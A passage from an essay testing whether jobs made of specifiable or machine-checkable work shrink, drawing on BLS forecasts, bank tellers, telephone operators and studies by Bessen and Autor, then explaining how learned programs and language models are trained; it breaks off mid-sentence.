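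Their forecast for all jobs was too high, so it is fairer to compare shares of employment. The three occupations' share of all jobs fell by about 17 per cent between 1984 and 1995, roughly halfway between the two forecasts. The BLS thought word processors had already caused most of the job losses they would cause, and its forecast implied a fall of 7 per cent. Leontief and Duchin thought word processors would save 80 per cent of a typist's time, and their forecast implied a fall of 31 per cent.

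Hunt and Hunt gave no numerical forecast of their own, but in 1986 they expected clerical jobs to keep growing, though more slowly than jobs in general. This was barely right for the period to 1995, and the result depends on how clerical jobs are classified. With cashiers added back in, clerical employment grew by 23.5 per cent, faster than total employment.

### The rule as a forecast

To use Karpathy's rule as a forecast, one has to decide which jobs consist of transforming information by a rote procedure. Typists, stenographers, payroll clerks, bookkeeping clerks, tellers, file clerks and cashiers plausibly qualify, at least for a large part of their work. Programmers don't, and secretaries do too many different things to classify either way.

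If the forecast is that specifiable jobs will shrink and others will grow, it is right for four of the eight occupations between 1984 and 1995. Stenographers, typists and payroll clerks declined, and programmers increased. But bookkeeping clerks, tellers, file clerks and cashiers also increased, with over a million more cashiers in 1995 than in 1984. A forecast that all eight occupations would grow would have been right for five.

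Three declines among seven clerical jobs is also not much better than chance. About a third of all the occupations BLS could compare shrank in those years, so seven chosen at random would include at least three shrinking ones about four times in ten. One of the three, stenographers, is a doubtful success for the rule because dictation machines, not programs, had been replacing them.

The rule does better as a forecast of relative growth. Five of the seven clerical jobs grew by less than the 21.8 per cent for all jobs, and programmers grew by more, so the rule was right for six of the eight jobs. It was wrong for file clerks and cashiers. File clerks are the stronger evidence against it, because the rules for filing are so simple. Cashiers also add up prices and take payment by a fixed procedure, but their numbers depended heavily on the growth of shops.

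Other clerical jobs fit the rule well. The number of adjustment clerks, who deal with customers' complaints and disputed bills, almost tripled between 1984 and 1995. The number of bill collectors more than doubled, and the number of teachers' aides rose by 63 per cent. All three jobs involve a lot of judgement and persuasion. BLS had forecast increases of only 18 to 28 per cent for them. Someone using Karpathy's rule alone might well have expected these jobs to do better than typing and payroll work.

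A person who sorts jobs today knows what happened to typists, and can make the rule fit by deciding that a cashier's real job is serving customers. A ranking published before the outcome was known avoids this problem of hindsight. The changes in staffing ratios that BLS built into its 1982–95 forecast are probably the closest thing to such a ranking, although they reflect everything the analysts expected to affect an occupation, not only whether a computer could do the work.

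Ranked from the largest expected fall to the largest expected rise, the seven clerical jobs are stenographers, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks, typists, tellers, payroll clerks and cashiers. Ranked from lowest to highest actual growth between 1984 and 1995, they are stenographers, typists, payroll clerks, tellers, bookkeeping clerks, file clerks and cashiers. Only stenographers and cashiers have the same position in both lists. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.39. With only seven occupations, it would have to be nearly 0.8 for us to confidently rule out chance.

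Data entry was rote for people but still hard to specify for a machine, so a forecaster would have had to apply the rule carefully. BLS had expected the occupation's staffing ratio to fall steeply, but the number of data-entry keyers rose by 12 per cent between 1984 and 1995. Asking what a programmer could specify would have produced a better forecast here than asking which jobs were repetitive.

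### To 2000 and after

The bureau's next comparison covers 1988 to 2000. The figures are again percentage changes, all from Alpert and Auyer.

| Occupation | BLS forecast, 1988–2000 | Actual, 1988–2000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Typists and word processors | −6.2 | −51.1 |
| Stenographers, court reporters and medical transcriptionists | −22.8 | −34.4 |
| Bookkeeping clerks | +0.9 | −5.6 |
| Secretaries, except legal and medical | +13.2 | −2.0 |
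| Payroll clerks | −2.4 | +2.1 |
| Bank tellers | +4.6 | +6.2 |
| File clerks | +10.2 | +10.2 |
| Computer programmers | +48.1 | +40.9 |
| Cashiers | +13.2 | +42.4 |
| All jobs | +15.3 | +21.7 |

BLS now expected fewer typists but underestimated how far their number would fall, from 985,000 in 1988 to 482,000 in 2000. It overestimated the combined employment of typists, secretaries and stenographers by more than a million. The number of bookkeeping clerks and secretaries also started to fall, about twenty years after spreadsheets and accounting packages went on sale.

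For the same eight occupations as before, the number of correct forecasts was:

| Forecast | Growth or decline, 1984–95 | Growth above or below that of all jobs, 1984–95 | Growth or decline, 1988–2000 | Growth above or below that of all jobs, 1988–2000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Specifiable jobs do worse | 4 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| BLS | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Every job grows | 5 | – | 5 | – |

The two periods overlap by seven years, so the second is only partly a new test. Even so, the rule gets the same score for absolute decline in both periods, with a different set of jobs declining in each. The number of payroll clerks fell in the first period and grew slightly in the second, while the reverse happened for bookkeeping clerks.

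The rule did as well on relative growth as the bureau's full system of industry forecasts and staffing ratios. Both were wrong only about cashiers. But most occupations grow more slowly than total employment, because a minority of fast-growing ones pull up the average. Almost 60 per cent of the 338 occupations that Alpert and Auyer examined grew by 20 per cent or less, so seven picked at random would include at least six slow growers about 15 per cent of the time. The result is encouraging for the rule but falls well short of proof.

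The bureau's errors also had a pattern that might support Karpathy's view. According to Alpert and Auyer, its analysts underestimated the effect of automation on secretaries, stenographers and typists, and overestimated its effect on manual workers such as packers. They expected the number of hand packers to fall by 12 per cent, but it rose by 61 per cent. They also wrongly expected bar-code readers to hold down the number of cashiers. Someone who thought of computers mainly as machines for transforming information might have avoided the mistake about packers, but probably not the one about cashiers.

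The bureau's forecast for travel agents was one of its worst. It predicted that their employment would grow by 54 per cent from 1988 to 2000, but it fell by 6 per cent. Booking a seat had been specifiable since the airlines' systems of the 1960s, yet the number of agents kept growing for decades. Then the internet let customers make bookings themselves, which nobody at the bureau had foreseen in 1988. A forecaster could have inferred from specifiability that the job was at risk, but not when employment would fall.

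The rule looks better over a longer period. In the BLS figures, clerical workers, excluding cashiers, made up 18.4 per cent of all workers in 1984 and 17.8 per cent in 2000. Office and administrative support made up 11.4 per cent in May 2025, so most of the fall in the clerical share came after 2000, even allowing for the different definitions. A student who avoided bookkeeping in 1984 because of the rule would have waited at least a decade to see the number of bookkeeping jobs fall, and could instead have spent much of a career in the occupation before the decline became serious.

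### Could a forecaster have just extended past trends?

A rule is useful only if it adds something to simpler methods, and the simplest is to assume that past growth will continue. Stekler and Thomas (2005), in *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000*, tested the Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecasts against this method. They extended the changes from 1976 to 1988 for another 12 years and compared both sets of forecasts with what happened. They concluded that the bureau's forecasts had mostly done about as well as simple extrapolation.

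The evidence for this comes mainly from forecasts for industries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) ranked 174 industries by growth no better than extrapolation did, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for each method. Of the 20 industries that grew fastest, BLS identified 12 and extrapolation identified 13. BLS's average error for individual industries was somewhat smaller, at 18.8 per cent against 24.6 per cent for extrapolation.

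For occupations, BLS did considerably better than extrapolation. Its average error for the nine major groups, including clerical work, was 5.9 per cent, compared with 13.8 per cent. The analysts' judgements about staffing ratios therefore seem to have improved the projections, even though Alpert and Auyer found that those judgements were the largest source of error.

Stekler and Thomas couldn't make the same comparison for individual occupations such as typists, because too many job definitions had changed since 1976. They could only measure how well the bureau had ranked 338 occupations by growth. They found a rank correlation of 0.43, which is much better than chance but leaves most of the differences between occupations unexplained.

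Older census figures show roughly how well extrapolation would have worked for clerks. The number of bookkeepers rose by about 10 per cent in the 1970s, and the number of bookkeeping clerks rose by 9.8 per cent between 1984 and 1995, so extending the trend would have given a better forecast than either BLS or the rule. The number of file clerks fell by 17 per cent in the 1970s, and extending that trend would have missed the 31 per cent rise that followed, as would applying the rule.

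## Why did jobs not follow the fate of their tasks?

The number of American bank tellers rose slightly between 1988 and 2000, although machines had taken over some of their most common tasks. People still had to do the typing, but the number of typists halved. A job can grow after machines take over some of its tasks if people buy more of what it provides when that gets cheaper. It can also shrink while its tasks remain if a machine lets somebody else do them. Pay and employment also depend on which tasks remain for people, and organisations sometimes take decades to install a machine that already works.

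Machines rarely take over everything a worker does. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen (2016) traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census to 2010 and found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared mainly because of automation. Others had disappeared because people no longer wanted the service, as with boarding-house keepers, or because another technology had replaced the one they used, as with telegraph operators.

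### Cash machines and bank branches

American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s, which took over much of the work of paying out cash and accepting deposits. From 1985 to 2002, the number of machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000, according to the economics website econlife (2015). Bessen (2015) argues in *Toil and Technology* that branches became cheaper to run because they needed fewer tellers, so banks opened more branches.

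By the usual figures, the number of teller jobs in urban branches fell slightly. The average urban branch went from about 20 tellers to 13, although MX, a banking software company, puts the starting number at 21. The number of urban branches grew by 43 per cent, according to Creators' *What Bank ATMs Teach Us About AI*, an opinion column. For every 100 original branches, with 2,000 tellers, there were later 143 branches with 1,859 tellers, or 7 per cent fewer. New branches made up for about four-fifths of the lost jobs, and the number of branches would have had to grow by 54 per cent to make up for all of them. The national increase in teller jobs may have come partly from elsewhere, such as smaller towns, or the figures may cover different years.

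Whether cheaper work leads to more jobs depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. Suppose the wages of one occupation are the whole cost of a product, and a machine cuts the labour needed for each unit by 1 per cent. The price falls by about 1 per cent and sales rise by about ε per cent. Employment therefore changes by about ε − 1 per cent, rising if ε is above 1 and falling if it is below 1.

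Most occupations account for only part of a product's cost. If an occupation's share is *S*, the same saving cuts the price by only *S* per cent and raises sales by *S* × ε per cent. Employment in that occupation then rises only if ε is greater than 1/*S*, assuming that employers can't shift work between occupations. If tellers' wages were 40 per cent of the cost of running a branch, the elasticity would have to be above 2.5.

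Cotton weaving shows how much demand can grow when machines reduce the labour a product needs. In the nineteenth century, machines eliminated 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, but Bessen reports that the number of American weavers grew. Output must therefore have risen more than fiftyfold. The growth lasted through the 1920s. After that, people had about as much cloth as they wanted, and as the machines improved further, employment first held steady and then fell.

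Employment in an automated occupation can grow for reasons other than automation. Bessen also mentions barcode scanners, which cut cashiers' checkout times by 18 to 19 per cent while the number of cashiers kept rising. The growth of shops is a likelier cause of that rise than the scanners, because a cashier's time is a small part of the price of groceries, so faster checkouts can't have lowered prices enough to raise sales very much.

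The same problem affects the story about tellers. *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches* (Hannan and Hanweck, 2008) found that much of the sharp rise in bank branches came from banks replacing the branches of thrifts (savings institutions). Thrifts have tellers too, so a bank branch that replaced a thrift branch did not necessarily add any jobs. *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, 2025) attributes the long expansion of branches to deregulation, which led to a wave of mergers and acquisitions in the 1980s and 1990s. Cash machines made branches cheaper, but nobody seems to know how many of the new branches opened for that reason.

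The number of tellers did eventually fall. The University of Michigan's Ford School puts it at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 in 2010. CareerPlanner, a careers website that reproduces an older government estimate, gives 502,700 for 2016. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* counts 339,200 in 2025, a third fewer than in 2016, and projects another 13 per cent fall by 2035. The height of the peak is uncertain, because the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports a fall of nearly 30 per cent since 2010, which implies fewer than 500,000 tellers in 2010.

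Teller jobs seem to have disappeared mainly because customers stopped coming to branches. According to the investment firm Vanguard, 9 per cent of bank customers called branches their main way of banking in 2025, down from 36 per cent in 2007. The United States had more than 90,000 branches at their peak around 2010 and has since lost about 20,000. Narayanan and colleagues found that banks were most likely to close branches where depositors moved their money for better interest rates. These customers also tended to be comfortable with banking by phone, so a bank risked less by closing the branch. If branches fell by about 22 per cent and tellers by about 30 per cent, closures account for most of the lost jobs and smaller staffs at the remaining branches for the rest.

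The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects both trends to continue. Customers can deposit cheques with a phone, newer cash machines can issue debit cards, and video kiosks let one teller serve several branches.

Computers had been posting deposits to accounts since around 1960, so this part of the work was specifiable half a century before the number of tellers declined. A forecaster in 1980 who expected cash machines to eliminate tellers would have been wrong for thirty years, and the eventual decline was caused by a device that did not exist in 1980. Bessen wrote in 2016 that the number of full-time-equivalent tellers had grown by 2 per cent a year since 2000, but his example is now out of date.

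### The tasks that stay behind

A teller who spends less time counting cash has more time to open accounts and explain loans. Whether such a change makes a job better paid depends on how the remaining tasks compare with the ones the machine took over. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, examine this with two occupations that both had a lot of routine work in 1980:

| | Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
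|---|---|---|
| Tasks open to automation | Recording transactions, reconciling bank statements | Compiling inventories, computing prices |
| Tasks left for people | Solving problems, making decisions | Counting, stocking and weighing goods |
| Workers in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Workers in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Typical hourly wage in 1980, after inflation | $13.07 | $14.30 |
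| Typical hourly wage in 2018, after inflation | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Someone applying Karpathy's rule in 1980 would have had little reason to expect different futures for accounting clerks and inventory clerks. But employment of accounting clerks fell by 32 per cent while their wages rose by 39 per cent, and employment of inventory clerks rose by 175 per cent while their wages fell by 13 per cent. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) contrast this with the conventional view that automation pushes workers in the affected occupations into less skilled, worse-paid work.

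Their explanation depends on tasks being bundled into jobs. Employers can't easily split a job into separate tasks and hire someone for each, so each worker in an occupation must be able to do every task that hasn't been automated. When computers took over the simple parts of bookkeeping, the harder parts remained. Fewer people could do them, so wages rose and employment fell. For inventory clerks, computers took over the more demanding tasks, such as working out prices, and left the lifting and counting. Many more people could then do the job, so employment rose and wages fell.

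Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 occupations. They compared official descriptions of each occupation's tasks from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks it had lost, kept or gained. They used a language model's numerical representations of the sentences to match tasks that the two sources described in different words. They then estimated the expertise each task required from how rare and specialised the words in its description were. "Luminance", for example, is almost a thousand times less common than "color".

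This measure is crude. It gives high scores to some old-fashioned words, such as "mop", and low scores to executives, because descriptions of their work are vague. Autor and Thompson partly correct the first problem with a list of words that ten-year-olds know. Still, the measure tracks pay fairly well. It alone accounts for 32 per cent of the differences in wages between occupations in 1980 and 49 per cent in 2018.

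Occupations that lost simple tasks tended to have rising wages and falling employment, while those that lost expert tasks tended to have falling wages and rising employment. Apart from this effect, occupations that gained tasks grew and those that lost them shrank. Autor and Thompson also calculated how the average expertise of each occupation would have changed if all its routine tasks from 1977 had disappeared. The calculated change predicted whether the occupation's wages rose or fell over the next four decades. A forecaster in 1980 could have made much the same estimate from a job description, even without the word counts.

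The employment results have other possible explanations. Autor and Thompson assume that demand for each occupation's work has an elasticity above 1, and they acknowledge that the number of bookkeepers may have fallen because businesses needed only a limited amount of bookkeeping. The rise in bookkeepers' wages is some evidence against this, because falling demand would normally hold wages down. But if the least skilled bookkeepers left first, the average wage would have risen even if nobody got a raise. The growth of warehouses and large shops probably also created many jobs for inventory clerks.

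### Managers who type their own letters

Word processors spared typists from retyping whole pages, but they also removed much of the reason for having a typist at all.

Suppose a typist can type a page in 6 minutes and a manager in 20. The manager takes 15 minutes to write a one-page letter by hand and 2 minutes to mark up each of two revisions, for a total of 19 minutes. On a typewriter, each revision requires retyping the page, so the typist spends 18 minutes typing the three versions. A manager who typed them all would spend an hour typing.

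With a word processor, making a correction takes about as long as marking it on paper. The manager can now write the whole letter at the keyboard in 24 minutes, 5 more than before. A typist with the same machine would still need 10 minutes. Unless the manager earns more than twice as much as the typist, the firm saves money when the manager types, and the letter doesn't have to wait in a tray. Before word processors, a fast, accurate typist was valuable mainly because mistakes took so long to fix.

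Karpathy's example of typing is therefore right that the job declined but misleading about why. The number of typists fell even though computers had not automated their central task, which was to turn someone else's words into keystrokes. The total amount of office typing may well have increased. Asking who else could do the work with the new machine would have been more useful than asking whether a programmer could specify the work, which would not have revealed the danger to typists' jobs.

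There is limited evidence that computers moved work from one occupation to another, though the idea is plausible. Bessen gives managers who type for themselves as an example, but doesn't measure how much typing they took over. He describes the same change in printing in more detail. Graphic designers used to draw a page and send it to typesetters, who assembled it and sent it back for corrections. In the 1980s, desktop publishing software let designers make the corrections on screen, so publishers employed more designers and fewer typesetters.

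One can add this kind of substitution to the earlier calculation. Let σ be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers shift work towards an occupation when it becomes cheaper relative to others. If a machine makes an occupation 1 per cent more productive and wages stay the same, its employment changes by about

(σ − 1) + *S* × (ε − σ) per cent,

and employment in the other occupations that contribute to the product changes by *S* × (ε − σ) per cent. Here *S* is the occupation's share of the wage bill. Suppose designers account for a fifth of a publisher's wages, ε is 0.5 and σ is 1.5. If designers become 10 per cent more productive, the publisher employs about 3 per cent more designers and 2 per cent fewer of everyone else. An automated occupation can thus grow at the expense of its neighbours even when the demand elasticity is below 1. (Bessen's own equations divide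 the term with *S* by ε, because his derivation leaves out the hiring that follows when output grows. The signs he goes on to test are the same either way.)

Sometimes the work moves to customers, as when airline passengers check themselves in at a kiosk. Bessen doesn't count this as automation, because it changes who does the work without necessarily reducing the amount of it. The distinction makes sense for economists measuring productivity, but a ticket agent can lose work either way.

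### Ninety years to replace the switchboard

Connecting a telephone call is about as specifiable as work gets, since the number identifies the line to connect to the caller's. In 1889, Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine to do it. In later versions, the caller turned a dial to send electrical pulses down the line, and the pulses moved a series of switches to connect the call. AT&T, which ran most of the American network, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and closed its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978.

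Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used AT&T's archives to find out why automation took so long. It was partly because the early machines weren't good enough. AT&T tested some in the early 1900s and found that they neither saved money nor improved the service. By 1917 the machines could match operators for speed and accuracy, and the company's engineers expected them to reduce the number of operators needed by 70 to 80 per cent.

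By then, AT&T had built its whole business around operators. The operator who answered a call also timed it, wrote the billing ticket, helped callers who had the wrong number and passed on emergencies. To automate the connection, the company had to find another way to do each of these things. It also needed new telephones, new directories and often new buildings, and it had to teach the public to dial. In a big city, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but a dial had only numbers. AT&T printed letters next to the numbers so that callers could dial the start of the name.

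Scale explains much of the remaining delay. A network of 45,000 subscribers has about a billion possible connections, so manual exchanges became disproportionately difficult to operate as cities grew. In a small town, a few operators could manage easily and a machine saved little. In 1940, when 60 per cent of AT&T's telephones had dials, more than 40 per cent of Americans still lived in rural areas. Staffing also mattered. Some independent companies installed Strowger's machines in small rural exchanges because it was hard to staff a switchboard there all night.

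AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, which may have made it slow to cut costs. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that regulation was the main reason for the delay, because the rules allowed the company to raise its prices when it invested in equipment. State-owned telephone services in other countries took about as long. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, while Australia's changeover lasted from 1912 to 1991. So the delay wasn't unique to AT&T, although none of the three services faced much competition.

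Rising demand meanwhile more than offset the savings in labour. Americans made about 5 billion telephone calls in 1902 and 34 billion in 1937. The number of workers per million calls fell by 36 per cent, but the industry's workforce more than quadrupled, from about 79,000 to 333,000.

When a town did switch to dial telephones, its operators' jobs disappeared quickly. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied 2,846 American cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940. The number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent immediately after the switch. These jobs had provided about 2 per cent of employment for young women.

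Feigenbaum and Gross traced individual operators from one census to the next, using family trees from a genealogy website because many of the women had married and changed their names. They compared the operators with similar working women in the same city, and with operators in cities that had not yet adopted the machines. Women who had been operators when the machines came were less likely to be working ten years later, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

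Younger women did better. In the cities that switched, later cohorts were as likely to have a job as earlier ones, and their wages do not appear to have fallen much, although the wage data are limited. Some took lower-paid work in restaurants, but many became typists and secretaries, often in industries that had not employed such workers before. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places that the Depression had hit hard.

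A forecaster in 1890 who reasoned that telephone operators' work could be automated because it was specifiable would have been right, but would have expected the job to disappear decades too early. A girl who avoided the job on that advice would have missed a long period of high demand for operators. A woman already working at a switchboard in the 1920s needed to know when her own city would switch to automatic exchanges, which depended on the city's size and AT&T's plans.

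### Did jobs that used computers grow?

Tellers and telephone operators could be unusual, so it helps to look at many occupations. Bessen calculated how fast hours worked grew in 317 American occupations during the 1980s, the 1990s and 2000 to 2013. He compared this growth with the share of workers in each occupation who told a government survey that they used a computer at work.

Occupations that used computers more grew faster. An occupation in which 42 per cent of workers used computers, the average share, grew about 1.1 percentage points a year faster than one without computers. The difference rises to 1.7 points when Bessen allows for how easily employers could move each kind of work abroad. This is a large effect, since average growth was only 1.2 per cent a year. Heavy computer use in one decade was followed by faster growth in the next, while fast growth did not lead to more computer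 use. This is some evidence that the growing occupations were not simply the ones that could afford computers.

Computer use was also not associated with job losses in occupations with an above-average amount of routine work, which used computers about as much as other occupations did. The results are less clear for office support and sales jobs, which are closest to Karpathy's examples. Bessen writes that these jobs tended to grow more slowly with computer use and seemed more affected by offshoring, but he concludes that computers were not associated with job losses there either.

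Bessen then asked whether an occupation suffered when other people in the same industry used computers. It apparently did, and this cancelled most of the gain, though the estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. For an average occupation, the two effects together added between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points a year to employment growth, depending on what else he took into account, and only the highest of these estimates is clearly different from zero. The results are good evidence against large overall job losses from computers, but not for large gains.

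The losses fell mainly on people with low wages. In the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, only 17 per cent of workers used a computer, and computer use in their industries was associated with a net loss of about 0.4 per cent of employment a year. In the highest-paid quarter, 70 per cent used one, and employment grew.

This may help to explain why, in Bessen's data, the amount of routine work in an occupation did not by itself predict computer use, whereas high wages and college degrees did. He suggests that it pays to automate an accountant's arithmetic before a file clerk's, even if the clerk does more routine work overall, because the accountant's time is more expensive.

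One weakness of Bessen's study is that it measures computer use rather than the automation of tasks, although he found a correlation of 0.45 between computer use and experts' ratings of how automated each occupation was. He also had to drop 24 occupations that did not appear in every census. They employed less than 3 per cent of workers, but any occupation that computers had eliminated would be among them. He does not claim that his analysis proves cause and effect.

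An occupation can grow while the routine work in it shrinks, so his results need not conflict with those of Autor and colleagues (2003), who found that people did less routine work in industries where computers spread. Suppose an economy of 1,000 workers has 100 clerks, who spend 60 per cent of their time on routine tasks. Computers reduce this to 30 per cent, and the number of clerks grows to 120. There are now 20 per cent more clerks, but their routine work has fallen by 40 per cent, from the equivalent of 60 full-time jobs to 36. If the whole workforce has meanwhile grown to 1,300, the clerks' share of it has also fallen, from 10 to 9.2 per cent.

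Changes within occupations can't be the whole answer, because Autor and colleagues also found that workers were moving out of routine occupations. Bessen's results on computer use by coworkers could explain some of that movement. When managers get word processors, the industry uses more computers and employs fewer typists, which is consistent with both studies.

The disagreement is about how much of the decline in routine work computers caused. Bessen thinks it was mainly due to other causes, such as offshoring, older kinds of machinery and firms moving work away from headquarters. In his May 2016 draft, he went further and rejected computers as a source of the relative decline in middle-wage jobs, but he dropped this claim from the October abstract. He also cites a study of small British firms in which Gaggl and Wright (2014) used a tax incentive to separate cause from effect. They found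 that computers and communications technology did replace routine office work, but this effect was smaller than the boost to nonroutine work.

The two sides may disagree less about what happened in offices than it appears, because Bessen's direct measure assigns each computer to the person who uses it. If an accountant gets a computer and no longer needs a file clerk, the accountant's occupation counts as computerised and growing, while the file clerk's counts as one that hardly used computers.

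## What can programs that learn do without explicit rules?

A learned program gets its behaviour from training on examples or rewards, so nobody has to write the rules it follows. Such programs now read handwriting, drive taxis and write software. Karpathy argues that they improve fastest at work whose results a machine can check, and results from 2026 support him on mathematics and code. But AI has also improved very quickly at freelance projects that only people can judge reliably, which his rule would not have predicted.

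### Reading a cheque and driving through a city

Hand-written rules kept confusing badly closed 9s with narrow 4s. The alternative is to collect digits that people have read and let a computer find a formula that gives the same answers. The programmer chooses the general form of the formula, which contains adjustable numbers, and an objective, which scores how well the formula's answers match the correct ones. A procedure called gradient descent then changes the numbers a little at a time in whatever direction improves the score.

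Suppose a scanner takes two measurements of each digit: the width of the gap in its loop, as a share of the loop's width, and the sharpness of its corners, from 0 to 1. The program combines them into

s = a × gap + b × sharpness + c

and turns s into p, the chance that the digit is a 4, with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Training starts with a, b and c at zero, which makes p 50 per cent for every digit.

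The two training examples are Mr Brown's open 9, with a gap of 0.3 and a sharpness of 0.1, and another customer's narrow 4, with a gap of 0.1 and a sharpness of 0.9. In each round, the computer works out (answer − p) × sharpness for each digit, where the answer is 1 for a 4 and 0 for a 9. It adds the two results, multiplies the sum by a step size, here 5, and adds the product to b. In the first round, b increases by 5 × (0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.1) = 2. The computer changes a and c in the same way, but replaces the sharpness with the gap for a and with the number 1 for c.

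| | a | b | c | Chance that the 9 is a 4 | Chance that the 4 is a 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| After one round | −0.50 | 2.00 | 0 | 51% | 85% |
| After two rounds | −1.19 | 2.41 | −1.82 | 13% | 56% |

After two rounds, the program favors the correct answer for both digits, although nobody wrote a rule that sharp corners suggest a 4. It has also learned the false rule that a wide gap suggests a 9, because that happens to be true of these two digits. Only more examples would correct this, which is why learned programs usually need so many.

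A neural network applies the same method to a much larger formula, with thousands to many billions of adjustable numbers arranged in layers. It can take the scanner's dots directly as input, so training also determines what the program measures.

In 2003, Autor and colleagues gave reading a scrawled cheque and driving a car through city traffic as examples of tasks that nobody understood well enough to program. They mentioned neural networks only in a footnote, as a technology under development that had played little part in the spread of computers. This described the economy fairly, although some banks had begun using neural networks to read cheques in the 1990s. By 2026, banking apps routinely read handwritten amounts on cheques from phone photographs, and banks keep staff for the doubtful cases.

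Driving took longer to automate, partly because a mistake can kill someone. Developers use labelled images to train networks to recognise pedestrians and vehicles, and recordings of traffic to train them to predict how those pedestrians and vehicles will move. They also test the software in simulators. Waymo, a sister company of Google, now carries passengers without a driver in parts of several American cities. It operates only in areas it has prepared for, and people still drive most of the cars in city traffic, so driving is less fully automated than reading cheques.

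Reading Brown's cheque is still nonroutine by the 2003 definition, but that definition no longer marks the limit of what computers can do. Autor and colleagues had allowed for this by writing that the need for explicit instructions was a binding constraint "at present". By 2014, Autor described learning from examples as computer scientists' way around Polanyi's paradox.

### How language models imitate and practise

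A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word, or piece of a word, comes next. Its training starts with an enormous collection of writing. The network assigns a probability to every possible next word in a passage, and gradient descent then raises the probability of the word that the author used. The usual objective is to minimise a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to that word. The penalty is 1.61 if the network gives "hours" a 20 per cent chance after "time and a half for work beyond 40", and 0.22 if it gives "hours" an 80 per cent chance.

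A model can learn by imitation without anyone defining a good letter or a sound argument, as long as people have written plenty of them. It can therefore learn something about almost any kind of office work, including work that nobody knows how to score. Karpathy nevertheless calls imitation a weaker method, presumably because a model that only copies people has no direct way to discover a better approach.

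Models can discover better approaches through practice, which researchers call reinforcement learning. Suppose the task is to write a payroll program that applies the earlier overtime rule. A test program enters 44 hours at $6 an hour, checks that the result is $276, and then tries several other cases. The model makes eight attempts, and two pass every test. In one common method, each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. Its credit is that reward minus the group's average, here 0.25, so the two successful attempts get +0.75 each and the six failures get −0.25. Training then makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely.

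If all eight attempts at a problem fail, each gets zero credit and the model learns nothing from them. Practice therefore works only once a model can sometimes succeed, and models usually reach that point by imitating people.

According to *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), automatic rewards for mathematics and programming mainly come from comparing the answer with a known one or from running unit tests, which are small programs that check whether another program works. Both methods require a right answer that a machine can recognise.

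### What makes a task verifiable?

Karpathy's verifiability is about how well an AI system can "practice" a task. He gives three conditions. The system must be able to start a new attempt after a failure, it must be able to make a lot of attempts, and some automatic process must be able to reward each one. His words for these are resettable, efficient and rewardable. Applied to some familiar kinds of work, they give roughly this picture:

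| Work | Can start again | Can make many attempts cheaply | Can get an automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a payroll program | Yes | Yes | Yes, from test cases |
| Writing a proof in a formal language | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a proof checker |
| Driving in a city | In a simulator | In a simulator | Partly: collisions are easier to count than discourtesy |
| Designing a logo | Yes | Yes | Only if a program can stand in for the client |
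| Opening a factory abroad | No | No | Profit or loss, years later |

Most specifiable tasks are also verifiable, because a programmer who can write the rule can use it to check answers. The category of verifiable tasks is larger because many results are easier to check than to produce. A mathematician may need years to find a proof, but a program can confirm each step by fixed rules. Unit tests and proof checkers are hand-written programs, so in these cases someone still has to write explicit rules for checking the result, but no longer for producing it.

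One of Karpathy's examples of verifiable work is "amount of time spent watching videos". A computer can measure this exactly, so a program can learn to choose videos that keep people watching, but the viewers may not be glad they watched. His conditions describe what a learned program can optimise, which may not be what anyone wants done.

### Training checks, buyers' checks and instructions

People also call work verifiable when a buyer can afford to check the finished product, but some work is verifiable in only one of the two senses. A program learning to read cheques is easy to score, because people have already read the examples. Once the program is in use, a bank that wanted to check every reading would need a clerk to read every cheque, which would cost about as much as having the clerk do the work. With a logo, the client can tell in a few seconds whether the finished design will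 do, but can't look at 100,000 attempts during training.

How precisely a task is stated is separate from how easily its result can be checked. "Find the shortest route through these 1,000 towns" is precise, yet confirming that a proposed route is the shortest can be very hard. "Make the poster friendlier" is vague, but the person who asked can judge the result at a glance. Karpathy's conditions mostly concern how good a model can become, but someone handing over real work also has to be able to explain the work and judge the result.

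Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built an economic model around the cost of having a machine do a task and the cost of having a person check it. In its simplest form, the costs are

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here i is the difficulty of the task, K is computing power, w is the wage, and S is the checker's experience. t is the time until the result proves right or wrong, which may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for an investment. A machine takes over the task if the cost to automate it is below w. A person can affordably check the result if the cost to verify it is below B, the most anyone will pay for checking.

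More experienced people check work faster, but they also earn more. If an expert with twice a colleague's experience takes half as long to check something but earns three times as much, the expert's check costs 50 per cent more.

The two thresholds divide work into four zones. Suppose that machines are cheaper than people for 60 of 100 tasks, that people can affordably check 50, and that 35 tasks are in both groups:

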